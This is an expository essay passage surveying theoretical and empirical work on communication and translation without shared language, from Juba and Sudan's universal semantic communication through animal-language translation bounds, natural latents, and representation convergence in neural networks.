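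Juba and Sudan prove the corresponding result for PSPACE-complete problems by imagining Bob with an Alice who never says anything. If he stops early and gives the right answer, there are passwords he has not tried, and an Alice with one of those passwords would have been just as silent. So he must have found the answer without help. A Bob who could always do that quickly could solve every problem in PSPACE by himself. The proof that Bob needs exponential time therefore assumes that this is impossible, which hardly any specialist doubts but nobody has proved.

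An Alice who can only factor integers is much weaker than the one in the main theorems, and Juba and Sudan treat such cases separately. In these cases, Alice has some "wisdom" that lets her solve a fair share of Bob's problems, and Bob can check each solution. He searches for two translators, one to put his problem into her language and one to turn her reply into a solution. As before, the search succeeds but can be extremely slow. For example, if Alice encrypts her replies, finding the second translator quickly would mean breaking the encryption.

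### What a successful Bob has learned

Even if Bob finds a protocol and Alice's factors pass every test, he may still have swapped the meanings of "left" and "right", as in the imagined conversation. If Alice labels the factors "left number" and "right number", Bob will never discover the mistake from their exchange, because multiplication gives the same result in either order. Juba and Sudan conclude only that Bob has learned to communicate with Alice to the extent that his goal requires.

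Some goals let a person discover that they have misunderstood. In *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, Sudan describes a tourist who asks the way in a city whose language she doesn't speak. If she mixes up left and right, she will end up in the wrong place and can then try another interpretation of the same directions. She can reach her destination without learning the local words for "mortgage" or "grandmother", so the theory does not refute Quine's argument. In *Compatibility among Diversity*, Juba cites that argument as a reason not to expect a general method for recovering another party's codebook, and recommends the more modest aim of achieving some effect in the world.

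A second reason for caution is that the protocol itself may produce the answer. In an example from *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008), Bob is a teacher who wants to know whether Alice can solve a class of problems that he can already solve. If he interprets what she writes in an elaborate enough way, the interpretation can produce the solution even when she has written gibberish. Juba and Sudan suggest limiting the computing power used to interpret her. A correct answer that comes through a very simple translator is much better evidence about Alice than one that comes through a translator able to solve the problem unaided.

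Juba and Sudan also describe how an Alice no cleverer than Bob could show some understanding. Bob sends her a function *f* that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and asks her to choose a secret *x*, send *f*(*x*), and reveal *x* later. If the *x* she reveals produces the *f*(*x*) she sent, she must have computed *f*, because she could not feasibly have found *x* any other way. She could also do this unprompted, in a one-way broadcast that gives *f*, then a long random-looking string *f*(*x*), then the steps of the calculation. A listener would at first fail to compress the recording, but once the steps arrived, could reduce the whole message to *f* and a short *x*. Juba and Sudan would accept this as a sign of intelligence.

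This does not fully answer Davidson's question of how anyone could recognise a language without translating any of it. The listener sees the message shrink only if he recognises the first part as a program and runs it, which already involves some translation.

### Printers, umbrellas and other goals

Few people both need to solve a Hex problem and have access to an all-powerful stranger. The slides for a 2009 talk, *Semantic Communication*, include this objection: "Who wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete server?" *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) replaces the problem with an arbitrary goal. Bob becomes a *user* and Alice a *server*, and both can act on their surroundings and observe them. An imaginary referee defines the goal by watching the surroundings and judging whether they are as the user wants them. A computer that sends a document to an unfamiliar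 printer succeeds if the right page comes out. Someone who consults a foreign weather site succeeds if he takes an umbrella on the days when it rains.

The server no longer has to be the more powerful party. A printer can compute far less than the computer that uses it, but it can put ink on paper.

The user cannot hear the referee, so he needs some way to tell how he is doing, which Goldreich and colleagues call *sensing*. For a goal that is achieved once and for all, such as delivering a package, a sensing rule must be both *safe* and *viable*. It is safe if it signals success only when the goal has been met. It is viable if, with each server in question, the user could do something that would produce the signal. Both conditions are needed, because a rule that never signals success is safe and one that always does is viable. Juba gives the example of someone who directs warehouse robots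 from a distance. If his cameras cannot see the delivery point, he may not notice a successful delivery, but that is acceptable as long as he can find out, for example by sending another robot to look.

Given safe and viable sensing, the user can do what Bob did and try one strategy after another, abandoning each as soon as he senses that it is failing. The main theorem of Goldreich and colleagues is that this works with every server in the class, even though the user does not know which one he has. For one-off goals, a strategy that works with all the servers exists only if a safe and viable sensing rule exists. Other goals repeat without end, such as printing every document that comes along. The user counts as successful at these if he fails only a finite number of times, and some of them can be met with no real feedback.

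That allowance for failure is reasonable for printers, where a wrong guess wastes a sheet of paper. It is less reasonable for someone asking a stranger which wild mushrooms are safe to eat. He would notice a mistake, but the first one could kill him. The theorem covers cases in which the user can recover from his errors, and he may make a very large number of them before he succeeds.

Juba also reports that if a sensing rule is safe with every helpful server, it is safe with every server, including hostile ones. The argument reuses the trick with the zeros. Suppose a hostile server could fool the rule. Another server could treat this user in the same hostile way and help only users who knew a secret opening. That server would still count as helpful, but it would fool the rule too, so the rule would not be safe with every helpful server.

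Juba applies this to the internet. Suppose a network changes the format of its packets, the small units in which it carries data, and an old device has to discover the new format by itself. The basic internet protocol never confirms that a packet arrived or that the receiver decoded it correctly. The device therefore has no feedback to sense, and a better search method would not help. Juba's design gets confirmation of delivery from another protocol, TCP. To check the decoding, it attaches a short tag calculated from the message with a secret key. A wrongly decoded message would almost certainly not match its tag. He also assumes that a short program can convert the old format into the new one, which leaves far fewer possibilities to search.

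### Making the search cheaper

Goldreich and colleagues prove that for a natural class of servers no universal strategy can do much better than trying everything. So the user has to know something about the server or get more information from it to save time.

Knowledge can be as simple as a good order of guessing. If the designer of the 60-bit password picked it from a list of 100,000 words, a Bob who starts with that list needs at most a tenth of a second. Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, generalise this idea. The server's designer has in mind a range of users to serve, described by a distribution *Q* that says how likely each protocol is. The user has his own distribution *P*, his guess about which protocols a typical server would accept. They measure the overlap as

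$$\alpha(P,Q)=\sum_u \min\{P(u),Q(u)\}$$

which is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose the designer expects half the users to follow protocol A and half to follow B, while Bob gives A a chance of 10 per cent and puts the rest on C. Then α is 0.1. Bob draws protocols at random from his own distribution, and about one draw in ten gives him A, which works.

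Juba and Sudan prove that if the server works quickly with the users it was built for, Bob's total time grows only as a power of 1/α. If he cannot decide between two theories about the server, he can split his guesses evenly between them, which slows him by only a constant factor. If his guesses barely overlap with the designer's, he again faces a search like the one for the password. In this model, common ground consists of expectations about how to communicate, and a modest amount makes an otherwise impractical search practical. The theorem doesn't cover how two systems with no shared history would come to have such expectations in common.

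The other way to save time is to learn more from each failure than that one strategy doesn't work. In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, Juba and Vempala consider goals that the user meets or misses in a single round, with a success signal immediately afterwards. They prove that his task is then equivalent to *online learning*, a standard problem in machine learning in which a program receives an input, makes a prediction, finds out whether it was right, and goes on to the next input. Researchers judge the program by the largest number of mistakes it could ever make. Here the input is whatever the user has just received, the prediction is what he sends, and he finds out from his sensing whether it was right. A learning method that makes at most *m* mistakes gives a user who fails at most *m* + 1 times, and a good universal user can also serve as a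 learning method.

So existing learning methods apply here. Suppose the right strategy is to add up ten incoming numbers, each multiplied by some weight, and send 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. With weights in the range that Juba and Vempala would call 8-bit, there are about 10³³ possible settings. But each mistake rules out a large share of the remaining settings, and the number of mistakes grows only as a power of the number of inputs and of the bits in each weight. This result confirmed, for a simple class of strategies, a conjecture by Goldreich and colleagues that some natural cases would avoid the exponential overhead.

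Negative results carry over too, and they are severe when the user has many possible messages. Suppose that he receives 20 bits and must send back 20 bits. Each bit he sends must depend on whether some particular selection of the incoming bits adds up to an odd number. Juba and Vempala show that if he hears only "right" or "wrong", any method can make more than 524,000 mistakes. If the feedback also identifies one bit that was wrong, he can limit his mistakes to at most 400. Slightly more informative error messages can thus make a server far easier to understand.

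These methods had not produced a practical system when Juba surveyed them in 2013. He thought it was too early to expect acceptable performance, and he still saw the password-like cases as the main obstacle.

### Different expectations about what will be said

Even two speakers of one language can expect different messages. Suppose the sender believes that message *m* has probability *P*(*m*), and the receiver believes it has probability *Q*(*m*). If both knew *P*, the sender could give likely messages short codes and rare ones long codes. The average code length would then be about *H*(*P*), the entropy of *P*, which is Shannon's measure of how unpredictable the messages are. Sudan points out that the usual codes can fail when *P* and *Q* differ even slightly and neither party knows the other's distribution.

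He reports a result, from joint work with Juba, Adam Kalai and Sanjeev Khanna, on how much longer the messages then need to be. The distance between the two sets of expectations is the largest disagreement over any single message:

$$\Delta=\max_m\left|\log_2\frac{P(m)}{Q(m)}\right|$$

So Δ = 2 means that the two parties never differ by more than a factor of four about how likely a message is. There is a way of coding whose average length is at most

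$$H(P)+2\Delta+C$$

bits, where *C* is a constant that does not depend on the two distributions.

An imaginary codebook shows where 2Δ comes from. Both parties own the same book, which lists a long random string of bits beside every possible message. The sender transmits the string for *m* from the beginning and stops once she considers every other message whose string starts with the same bits less likely than *m* by a factor of more than $2^{2\Delta}$. The receiver looks up all the messages that fit the bits he received and picks the one he thinks most likely. His estimate for each message can differ from hers by a factor of up to $2^{\Delta}$, so the ratio between two messages can shift by a factor of at most $2^{2\Delta}$, and he still ranks *m* first. Each doubling of the factor she requires takes about one more bit, so the $2^{2\Delta}$ margin adds about 2Δ bits.

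If the messages have an entropy of 5 bits and Δ = 2, the bound is 9 bits plus the constant. If the parties can disagree by a factor of 1,000, it is about 25 bits plus the constant. With that much disagreement, it would be better to ignore expectations and use a numbered list of messages agreed in advance, since 20 bits would always be enough for a million possible messages. If the receiver considers a message impossible that the sender might actually send, Δ is infinite and the bound sets no limit.

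The result gives an upper limit on what a good code needs, but does not show that every code needs that much. It also assumes a lot of common ground, since the two parties share a list of messages and, in effect, the random book. It therefore describes colleagues with different backgrounds better than it describes Bob and Alice. Sudan says that the need for shared randomness weakens the result.

### What the model assumes

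All the results about strangers require a server that stays willing to help however much nonsense it receives. A printer meets this condition by design, but an animal that loses interest or swims away does not, nor does an extraterrestrial who stopped transmitting a thousand years ago. Someone who has only recordings, and no replies, needs different theorems.

Alice and Bob must also already share a few conventions. They take turns, and each knows when the other has finished. Juba and Sudan admit that one might question this assumption for communication between planets, and they hope to remove it later. Turn-taking would also be slow over such distances. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is a little over four light years away, so each question and answer would take about eight and a half years. If Bob had to wait for every reply, he would need up to nine million years to find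 the 20-bit password that took him a second on Earth.

Bob must be able to check whether he has achieved his goal, which excludes most of what people would like to ask. He can test a factor of a number, a printed page or directions to the station. If he asks Alice whether her planet has oceans, he cannot send a robot to look, and an interactive proof does not help because the answer depends on her planet, not on a calculation. If one protocol translated her reply as "yes" and another translated it as "no", he could not test which was right. He could still believe her if he had another reason to trust his translation, such as its success on many questions he could check, but the theorems do not guarantee that such a translation will also be right about the oceans.

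## Theorems on when a translation can be found

A biologist with an archive of whale recordings has only the messages that the animals sent to one another. She can't use the method that Juba and Sudan gave Bob, because she has nobody to send her guesses to and no goal that would show her whether she had understood. Whether she could translate the messages depends on how much information the recordings contain and whether the whales have concepts that correspond to hers, and there are now theorems on both.

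### Translating from recordings alone

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) starts by defining success in terms of an imaginary mermaid who is fluent in English and in the language of sperm whales. Her translation is the true one by definition, and any other translator's error is the share of whale messages that it translates differently from her. Where English has no words for something, she gives the closest description she can, so she might translate a conversation about the whales' sonar as "(something about echolocation)". Postulating a mermaid sets aside Quine's claim that no fact makes one translation correct. The definition is of no practical use to a biologist, who cannot consult the mermaid.

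She does have a *prior*, a rule that gives every possible English translation a probability based on how plausible it is. A language model can serve as a prior because its training text contains facts as well as grammar. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large model, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" over 1,000 times more likely than the same sentence with "father". The prior also has to suit the speaker. GPT-3 rated "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times more likely than "I just ate a giant squid". When the words "A sperm whale said:" came first, it rated the squid sentence over 5,000 times more likely than the cheeseburger one.

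The biologist then takes a family of candidate translators and picks the one whose translations are most plausible taken together. If the recordings are $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and the prior is *ρ*, she picks the translator *f* that maximises

$$\rho(f(x_1))\times\rho(f(x_2))\times\cdots\times\rho(f(x_m))$$

If the family included every possible translator, some could win by making up fluent English, and the method would be useless. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore restrict the family. Each translator must give different messages different translations, so it can't turn everything into "Hello". It must also be simple in some way, for example by translating each paragraph without seeing the others.

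Suppose such a translator wrongly turns "reef" into "ocean basin" in one paragraph. A whale then says it has just returned from the ocean basin, but in the next paragraph it describes the sea turtles at the reef, so the two paragraphs no longer fit together. If the translator makes the same mistake everywhere, the turtles end up in the ocean basin, which GPT-3 also rated as unlikely, presumably because turtles don't live that deep. The translator could change the turtles into something else, but that would cause problems in other passages about turtles. The hope is that, over enough messages, implausible results like these will expose every seriously wrong translator.

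### Who eats whom

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate how this could work with a few sentences about fish.

| Welsh | English |
|---|---|
| bwytaodd siarc siarc | sharks eat salmon |
| bwytaodd eog bennog | salmon eat herring |
| bwytaodd siarc eog | sharks eat sharks |
| | herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals) |

Someone who knows no Welsh could work out roughly what the words mean. "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does, which suggests they match. Then "eog" must be salmon, which sharks eat, and "bennog" must be herring.

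This translation depends on the sentence saying that sharks eat sharks. If both lists lacked it, the Welsh sentences would describe a chain of three animals and the English ones a chain of four. The Welsh chain could then equally well be sharks, salmon and herring or salmon, herring and mysidacea. Hearing the same Welsh sentences again would not show which.

The general model replaces the fish with a network of concepts, in which a link from one concept to another stands for a fact such as "sharks eat salmon". English has *n* concepts. The source language, the one to be translated, has *r* of them, and the learner does not know which. Each possible link in the source language copies English with probability *α*. Otherwise a separate random draw decides whether it exists. So *α* measures common ground. At 1 the two languages agree on every fact about the shared concepts, and at 0 they agree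 only by chance. The average number of links from each concept is *d*, a rough measure of how complex the language is, and *m* is the number of recorded sentences. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the most plausible translator has an error of at most

$$O\left(\frac{\log n}{d\,\alpha^2}+\sqrt{\frac{r\log n}{\alpha^2 m}}\right)$$

where the *O* means that the bound leaves out a constant multiplier.

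The second term comes from having too few recordings. It shrinks as *m* grows, though four times as many recordings only halve it. The first term does not contain *m* at all. It comes from ambiguities like the one in the chain of fish, which would remain even if the biologist recorded every sentence in the language. For *n* = 10,000, and leaving out the constant, it comes to:

| Common ground *α* | Links per concept *d* | First term |
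|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.18 |

An error of 0.92 is little better than getting everything wrong. No amount of further recording would reduce it, but a richer language would. With five times as many links per concept, the same scarce common ground gives an error of 0.18. Complexity can therefore make up for a lack of common ground, but because *α* is squared, half the common ground requires four times as many links.

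The table shows only how the term scales and omits the full theorem's constant of 64. If the two languages have the same 10,000 concepts and a tenth of all possible links exist, the error bound for the first row is about 2.9. An error cannot exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee an error below 10 per cent with the same *α* and the same density of links, the languages would need about 400,000 concepts, each linked to about 40,000 others. The proof was not designed to give the smallest possible constant, so the method may work on much smaller languages. The bound in the full theorem also depends on the links in the source language, so the complexity of English would not make a simple animal code easier to translate.

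Goldwasser and colleagues tested the model on randomly generated languages with ten English concepts. With nine source words, there are 3,628,800 ways to match words to concepts, and their program tried them all. Its errors fell as the agreement and the number of sentences rose. In a second set of tests, they held agreement at 0.5 and found that larger source languages were easier to translate. These tests support the theorem's less obvious claim about complexity, but only for languages built to fit the model. The theorem is not yet a practical method, because twenty words can be matched to twenty concepts in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and the proof doesn't include a faster way to search them.

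### Nonsense in both languages

The fish example depends on sentences being made of parts that keep their meanings. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider a model without this assumption, in which the common ground is *common nonsense*, meaning things that nobody would say in either language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". In this model, a randomly chosen share *α* of all possible sentences is common nonsense.

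A wrong translator will eventually turn a sensible message into nonsense. Suppose it gets a share *ε* of messages wrong. Each wrong translation has a chance of about *α* of being nonsense, so the translator survives *m* recordings with a probability of about $e^{-\alpha\varepsilon m}$. If the family Θ contains |Θ| translators, then on average fewer than one that bad will survive once *ε* is larger than $\ln|\Theta|/(\alpha m)$. The actual theorem has the same form:

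$$\text{error}\le O\left(\frac{\ln|\Theta|}{\alpha\,\min(m,|T|)}\right)$$

Here |*T*| is roughly the number of different messages in the source language. The minimum is there because a repeat recording of a message doesn't rule out any more translators.

For example, a language with 100 words has 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, possible word-for-word translators. If *α* is 0.1, and again leaving out the constant, an error of 10 per cent requires about 36,000 recordings and about as many different messages. If the animals produce only 500 different messages, the bound on the error is above 7, which is useless however long the biologist keeps recording. With 100,000 words, the requirement rises to about 105 million recordings.

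If the mermaid translated every recording for her, the standard bound for learning from examples would require about a tenth as many. In theory, having no translated examples multiplies the amount of data needed by only about 1/*α*. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some families of translators no method can beat their bound by more than a constant factor. But in evaluations they cite on human languages, systems without translated examples did worse than systems with them, even when the systems without them had several orders of magnitude more text. Better search methods might close that gap, since the theorems put no limit on computing time.

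The synthetic test of this model used 100,000 source sentences, a million target sentences and 100,000 randomly chosen translators. As predicted, error fell as the share of nonsense sentences rose. But the test was easy, because a randomly chosen wrong translator gets nearly every sentence wrong. If half of all sentences are nonsense, each recording therefore rules out about half of the remaining wrong translators, and about 17 recordings are enough to find the right one.

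A translator whose only error is swapping "left" and "right" is much harder to detect, because most sentences contain neither word, and those that do usually make just as much sense after the swap. The theorem still implies that enough recordings would reveal the error, because it assumes that nonsense is distributed at random, so a sentence can make sense when its swapped version does not. That assumption does not hold for this swap in real languages. Goldwasser and colleagues use it as an example of an ambiguity that can remain.

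Nobody has measured *α* for an animal. The model also assumes that English can express everything in the source language, so the mermaid never needs a placeholder like "(something about echolocation)". The theorems therefore show that recordings can be enough for translation when two systems share enough structure, but they do not establish that whale communication and human language share that much.

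### Judging a translator by its output

*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a way for a biologist to test a translator. She translates each turn of a conversation separately, then shuffles the translations. A language model compares the original order with the shuffled one and picks the one that makes more sense. If it picks the original about half the time, it is doing no better than chance, and the biologist has learned little. A score well above half is a good sign, because a translator that invents each turn without seeing the others has no way to make them fit together.

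They tried this with fifteen language models as translators, on human languages with little text available and on ten artificial languages that GPT-5 had generated to be unlike human ones. The shuffle scores correlated highly with a standard score that compares each translation with a known correct one. The test can fail a perfect translator if the animals' turns don't depend on one another. In one imagined example, cows repeat "I'm here. Where are you?", and no order makes more sense than another. The test can also pass a translator that consistently swaps left and right, because the story will still be coherent.

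Biologists often test their ideas by playing sounds to animals and watching how they respond, but this can disturb or harm them. Paradise and colleagues ask how much a researcher loses by only listening. In their model, each playback experiment provides one bit of information about which translator is best, as if every result ruled out half of the candidates. Suppose a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment. A listener with a quarter of the experimenter's budget can afford 600 recordings for each experiment the experimenter runs. If there are many experiments, there is a 99 per cent probability that the listener's translator will score within about 0.05 of the experimenter's on a scale from 0 to 1.

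That is a strong case for starting with recordings, and Paradise and colleagues claim no more than that. But the score measures how plausible the translations are, given whatever else the researcher has observed. If a mistake leaves every translation plausible, the comparison doesn't count the benefit of exposing it by experiment. The tourist who mixed up left and right discovered the mistake by walking to the wrong place, and an experiment can reveal a mistake in the same way.

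### Concepts that two models must share

The mermaid's translations work only if whales and people have corresponding concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when such a correspondence must exist. In their version, Alice and Bob are equals, each with a statistical model of the same observations. The models make identical predictions but may use different *latent variables*, which are unobserved quantities that explain the observations. Alice wants to be sure that some rule would turn Bob's latent variable into hers, whatever his is.

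Take a gas that has settled in a closed container. One observation is the exact motion of all the molecules in a region on the left, and the other is the same for a region some distance away on the right. Alice explains them using temperature, which has two useful properties:

- *Mediation*: once you know the temperature, the left region tells you nothing more about the right one. Before you know it, fast molecules on the left lead you to expect fast ones on the right.
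- *Redundancy*: you can work out the temperature from either region alone, because each has enough molecules to give a very precise estimate.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable a *natural latent* if it mediates between the observations and is redundant across them. Their main theorem is that any mediating variable determines every redundant one.

If Bob's latent variable mediates between the two regions, it must determine the temperature, even if he has no word for temperature and has never thought about it. Suppose the variable left open whether the temperature is 20 or 30 degrees. The regions are independent given his variable, so there would be some chance that the molecules on the left move as they would at 20 degrees while those on the right move as they would at 30. But this can't happen, because the two regions always give the same temperature.

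This means that Alice has her guarantee if her latent variable is natural. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has it *only* if her variable is natural, as long as Bob may use any variable that mediates. Bob could use the complete state of the right region, which mediates because once he knows it, the left region tells him nothing more about the right. Alice's variable must then be recoverable from the right region alone. Bob could also have chosen the left region, so her variable must be recoverable from either region alone, which is the redundancy condition.

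Suppose Alice's variable combines the temperature with the speed of one molecule on the left. It still mediates, but it is no longer redundant. If Bob's variable is the state of the right region, he can work out the temperature, but no rule could give him the speed of that molecule. He could supply the speed if he happened to keep track of the left region, but Alice has no guarantee that he does.

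The guarantee also covers translation in only one direction. Bob's record of the molecules determines the temperature Alice uses, but she can't recover his record from it. If both use natural latents, each can translate the other's latents.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and the theorem allows for that. In the paper's main example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then tosses it another 1,000 times. The coin's bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first majority is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins very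 close to fair.

The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias can determine the majority in the first batch with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, which is twice the redundancy error. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds and is not too loose. The bound gets worse when there are many observations, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping them, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

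### What the guarantee leaves open

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity accounts for everything that connects the two observations and you can always work out the same value of it from either observation alone. The heights of fathers and sons don't meet this condition. Tall fathers tend to have tall sons, but you can't reliably work out the same informative quantity from either height alone. If one scientist explained the connection by certain genes and another by different causes, the theorem would not guarantee that either could translate the other's explanation.

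Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions about the two observations. They may disagree about other things, but if Bob has a faulty theory of gases, the theorem doesn't apply to his idea of temperature. This condition is similar to Davidson's requirement that interpreters presume a large body of agreement, but more exact. It is demanding for two systems with different senses, which may not have two observations in common.

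Even when the guarantee holds, it only shows that a rule exists. Bob's latent variable could be an encrypted copy of the state of the right region. That would still determine the temperature, but Alice might never work out how to calculate the temperature from it. Wentworth and Lorell say that two agents who want to talk could look for natural latents and attach words to them, but would still have the hard task of working out which of their words correspond.

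Researchers have tried to make natural latents easier to find in data. An earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, concerns a weaker kind of latent variable, called *stochastic*, whose value neither observation has to determine. The latent variable and the two observations only have to form a trio in which each mediates between the other two, and researchers can search a dataset for such trios. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a natural latent of the stronger kind also exists, with an error at most nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw in the proof.

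A year later, Lorell (2026) announced a new proof in *Redux* that he had produced with the help of language models and checked with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Its bound multiplies the error by 1,771 instead of nine. A stochastic latent with an error of only 0.001 bits would then guarantee a natural latent with an error of up to about 1.8 bits, more than the uncertainty of a coin toss. Commenters on the post have since reduced the factor to 96, which lowers that limit to about 0.1 bits, and Lorell expects the true value of the factor to be around 2. He chose not to write the proof out in prose and said he had no idea why the problem was so difficult.

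*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, a post from March 2026, compares natural latents with *condensation*, Sam Eisenstat's theory of how to divide a description of the world into concepts. Condensation also has theorems on when two agents with different inner workings will end up with the same latent variables.

None of this explains why two systems would come to share structure. Ziyin and Chuang prove that this happens in one simple kind of neural network, the deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add. If two such networks of different sizes are trained in the usual way on different data, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, up to a rotation. The lists of numbers differ, but the items they stand for are arranged the same way in space, so a single rotation would translate between them. This is surprising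 because most of the solutions that fit the data best do not have this property, yet training finds one that does. The proof also suggests at least six ways the match could break down. The networks that people actually use are not linear, so researchers have to train them and compare them.

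## Experiments on exchange between networks trained separately

Researchers have compared networks of common kinds by measuring how similar their internal states are and by testing whether one network can use another's.

An early test, *model stitching*, joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple conversion layer, which is trained to connect them. If the combined network performs well, the second network can use the first one's internal states after that conversion. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 study in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined an image network trained on objects to one trained on places. The combination still worked well, and early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

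Huh and colleagues proposed that such cases belong to a general trend, in which networks trained for different purposes and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggested that larger networks would converge more because a network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best of them, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

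Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every kind of observation preserves all the information about events. In that world, a network that learns which observations tend to occur together ends up with the same similarities between events whether it is trained on pictures or text. As with natural latents, the guarantee depends on both systems having access to the same things. Huh and colleagues accept that real pictures and texts often don't meet this condition, since a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw.

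### Counting shared neighbours

An image network and a language network take different inputs and produce lists of different lengths, so nobody can compare their numbers directly. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures whose lists were most similar to its own in the image network. Then they found the ten captions most similar to its caption in the language network, and counted how many of the same pairs turned up both times. If there are *n* pairs with *k* neighbours each, and $m_i$ is the number of neighbours that the two networks agree on for pair *i*, the score is

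$$S=\frac{m_1+m_2+\cdots+m_n}{nk}$$ A score of 1 means that every item has the same neighbours in both.

Better language models tended to score higher with image networks, as the hypothesis predicts. But the scores only reached about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so it doesn't explain the overlap. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the networks.

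Other measures compare all the similarities among the items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these global measures can rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. A larger network usually represents each item with a longer list of numbers, and with only 1,024 items, longer lists make accidental similarity more likely. Larger networks also have more layers. Researchers commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which will tend to be higher by chance when it is picked from 700 comparisons than from 50.

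To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, repeated the whole comparison, and did this many times. Let *c* be the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The calibrated score is then

$$S_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{S-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

If the raw score is 0.16 and *c* is 0.02, for example, the calibrated score is about 0.14.

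Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and image networks. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them. They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, not a refutation.

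Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept *k* at ten and enlarged the collection searched for neighbours. The score between image and language networks fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, which is less than one shared neighbour for every twelve items. Two image networks, by contrast, continued to share neighbours as the collection grew. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the image network can find a car in the same pose while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car.

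*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that this drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues themselves report that the score holds steady if *k* grows with the collection. The networks therefore still share broad categories in larger collections, but they don't agree on the finer arrangement inside a category, and neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced that agreement.

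In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the agreement is only local. For each network, they joined all 1,024 items into a single tree with the smallest total length, then counted the links that the two trees shared. This score also rose with the size of the networks, and across the 204 pairs it correlated at 0.968 with the score for neighbours. When the researchers also required the shared links to have similar lengths, most of the agreement disappeared. At a setting where a 10 per cent difference in length removes about 60 per cent of a link's weight, both scores fell to less than two fifths of their original values.

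However, the tree is a weaker test of global structure than it seems. A tree of this kind always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the tree, so some of the very high correlation comes from how the tree is constructed. The result about lengths doesn't have this problem and agrees with what Gröger and colleagues found.

### Translating embeddings without examples

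If two networks arrange the same texts in a similar way, we might be able to translate between their embeddings without any examples of the same text embedded by both. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with a method called vec2vec. They imagine someone who has stolen a database of embeddings but has neither the original texts nor the model that produced them. He knows the texts are in English, and he has a different embedding model.

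His position is close to that of the biologist with the whale recordings, since he has plenty of material from both sides and no translated examples. Jha and colleagues gave vec2vec a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different passages. It trains a translator under several requirements at once:

1. Small networks convert the embeddings of either model into a common format, and others convert them back out into either model's own format.
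2. Further networks, acting as critics, try to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them. Critics do the same for the common format, where the two models' embeddings should be indistinguishable.
3. An embedding that goes into the common format and back into its own model's format should come out unchanged.
4. An embedding translated into the other model's format and back should also come out unchanged.
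5. Two texts that were similar before translation should be equally similar after it.

A translator could meet the last three requirements and still be wrong. It might rearrange the embeddings in a way that keeps all their similarities and that translating back reverses. Only the critics could detect this, and only if the rearranged embeddings differed as a group from real ones. If the arrangement were as regular as the chain of fish, it would fit in more than one position. So the method's success is evidence that the two arrangements are irregular in the same way.

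Jha and colleagues scored each translation by comparing it with the target model's embeddings of 8,192 texts, including the original text. They counted the translation as correct if the original text's embedding was the closest.

| Translation | Wikipedia-based text | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to Granite | 99% | 51% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 1% |
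| E5 to GTR | 82% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% |

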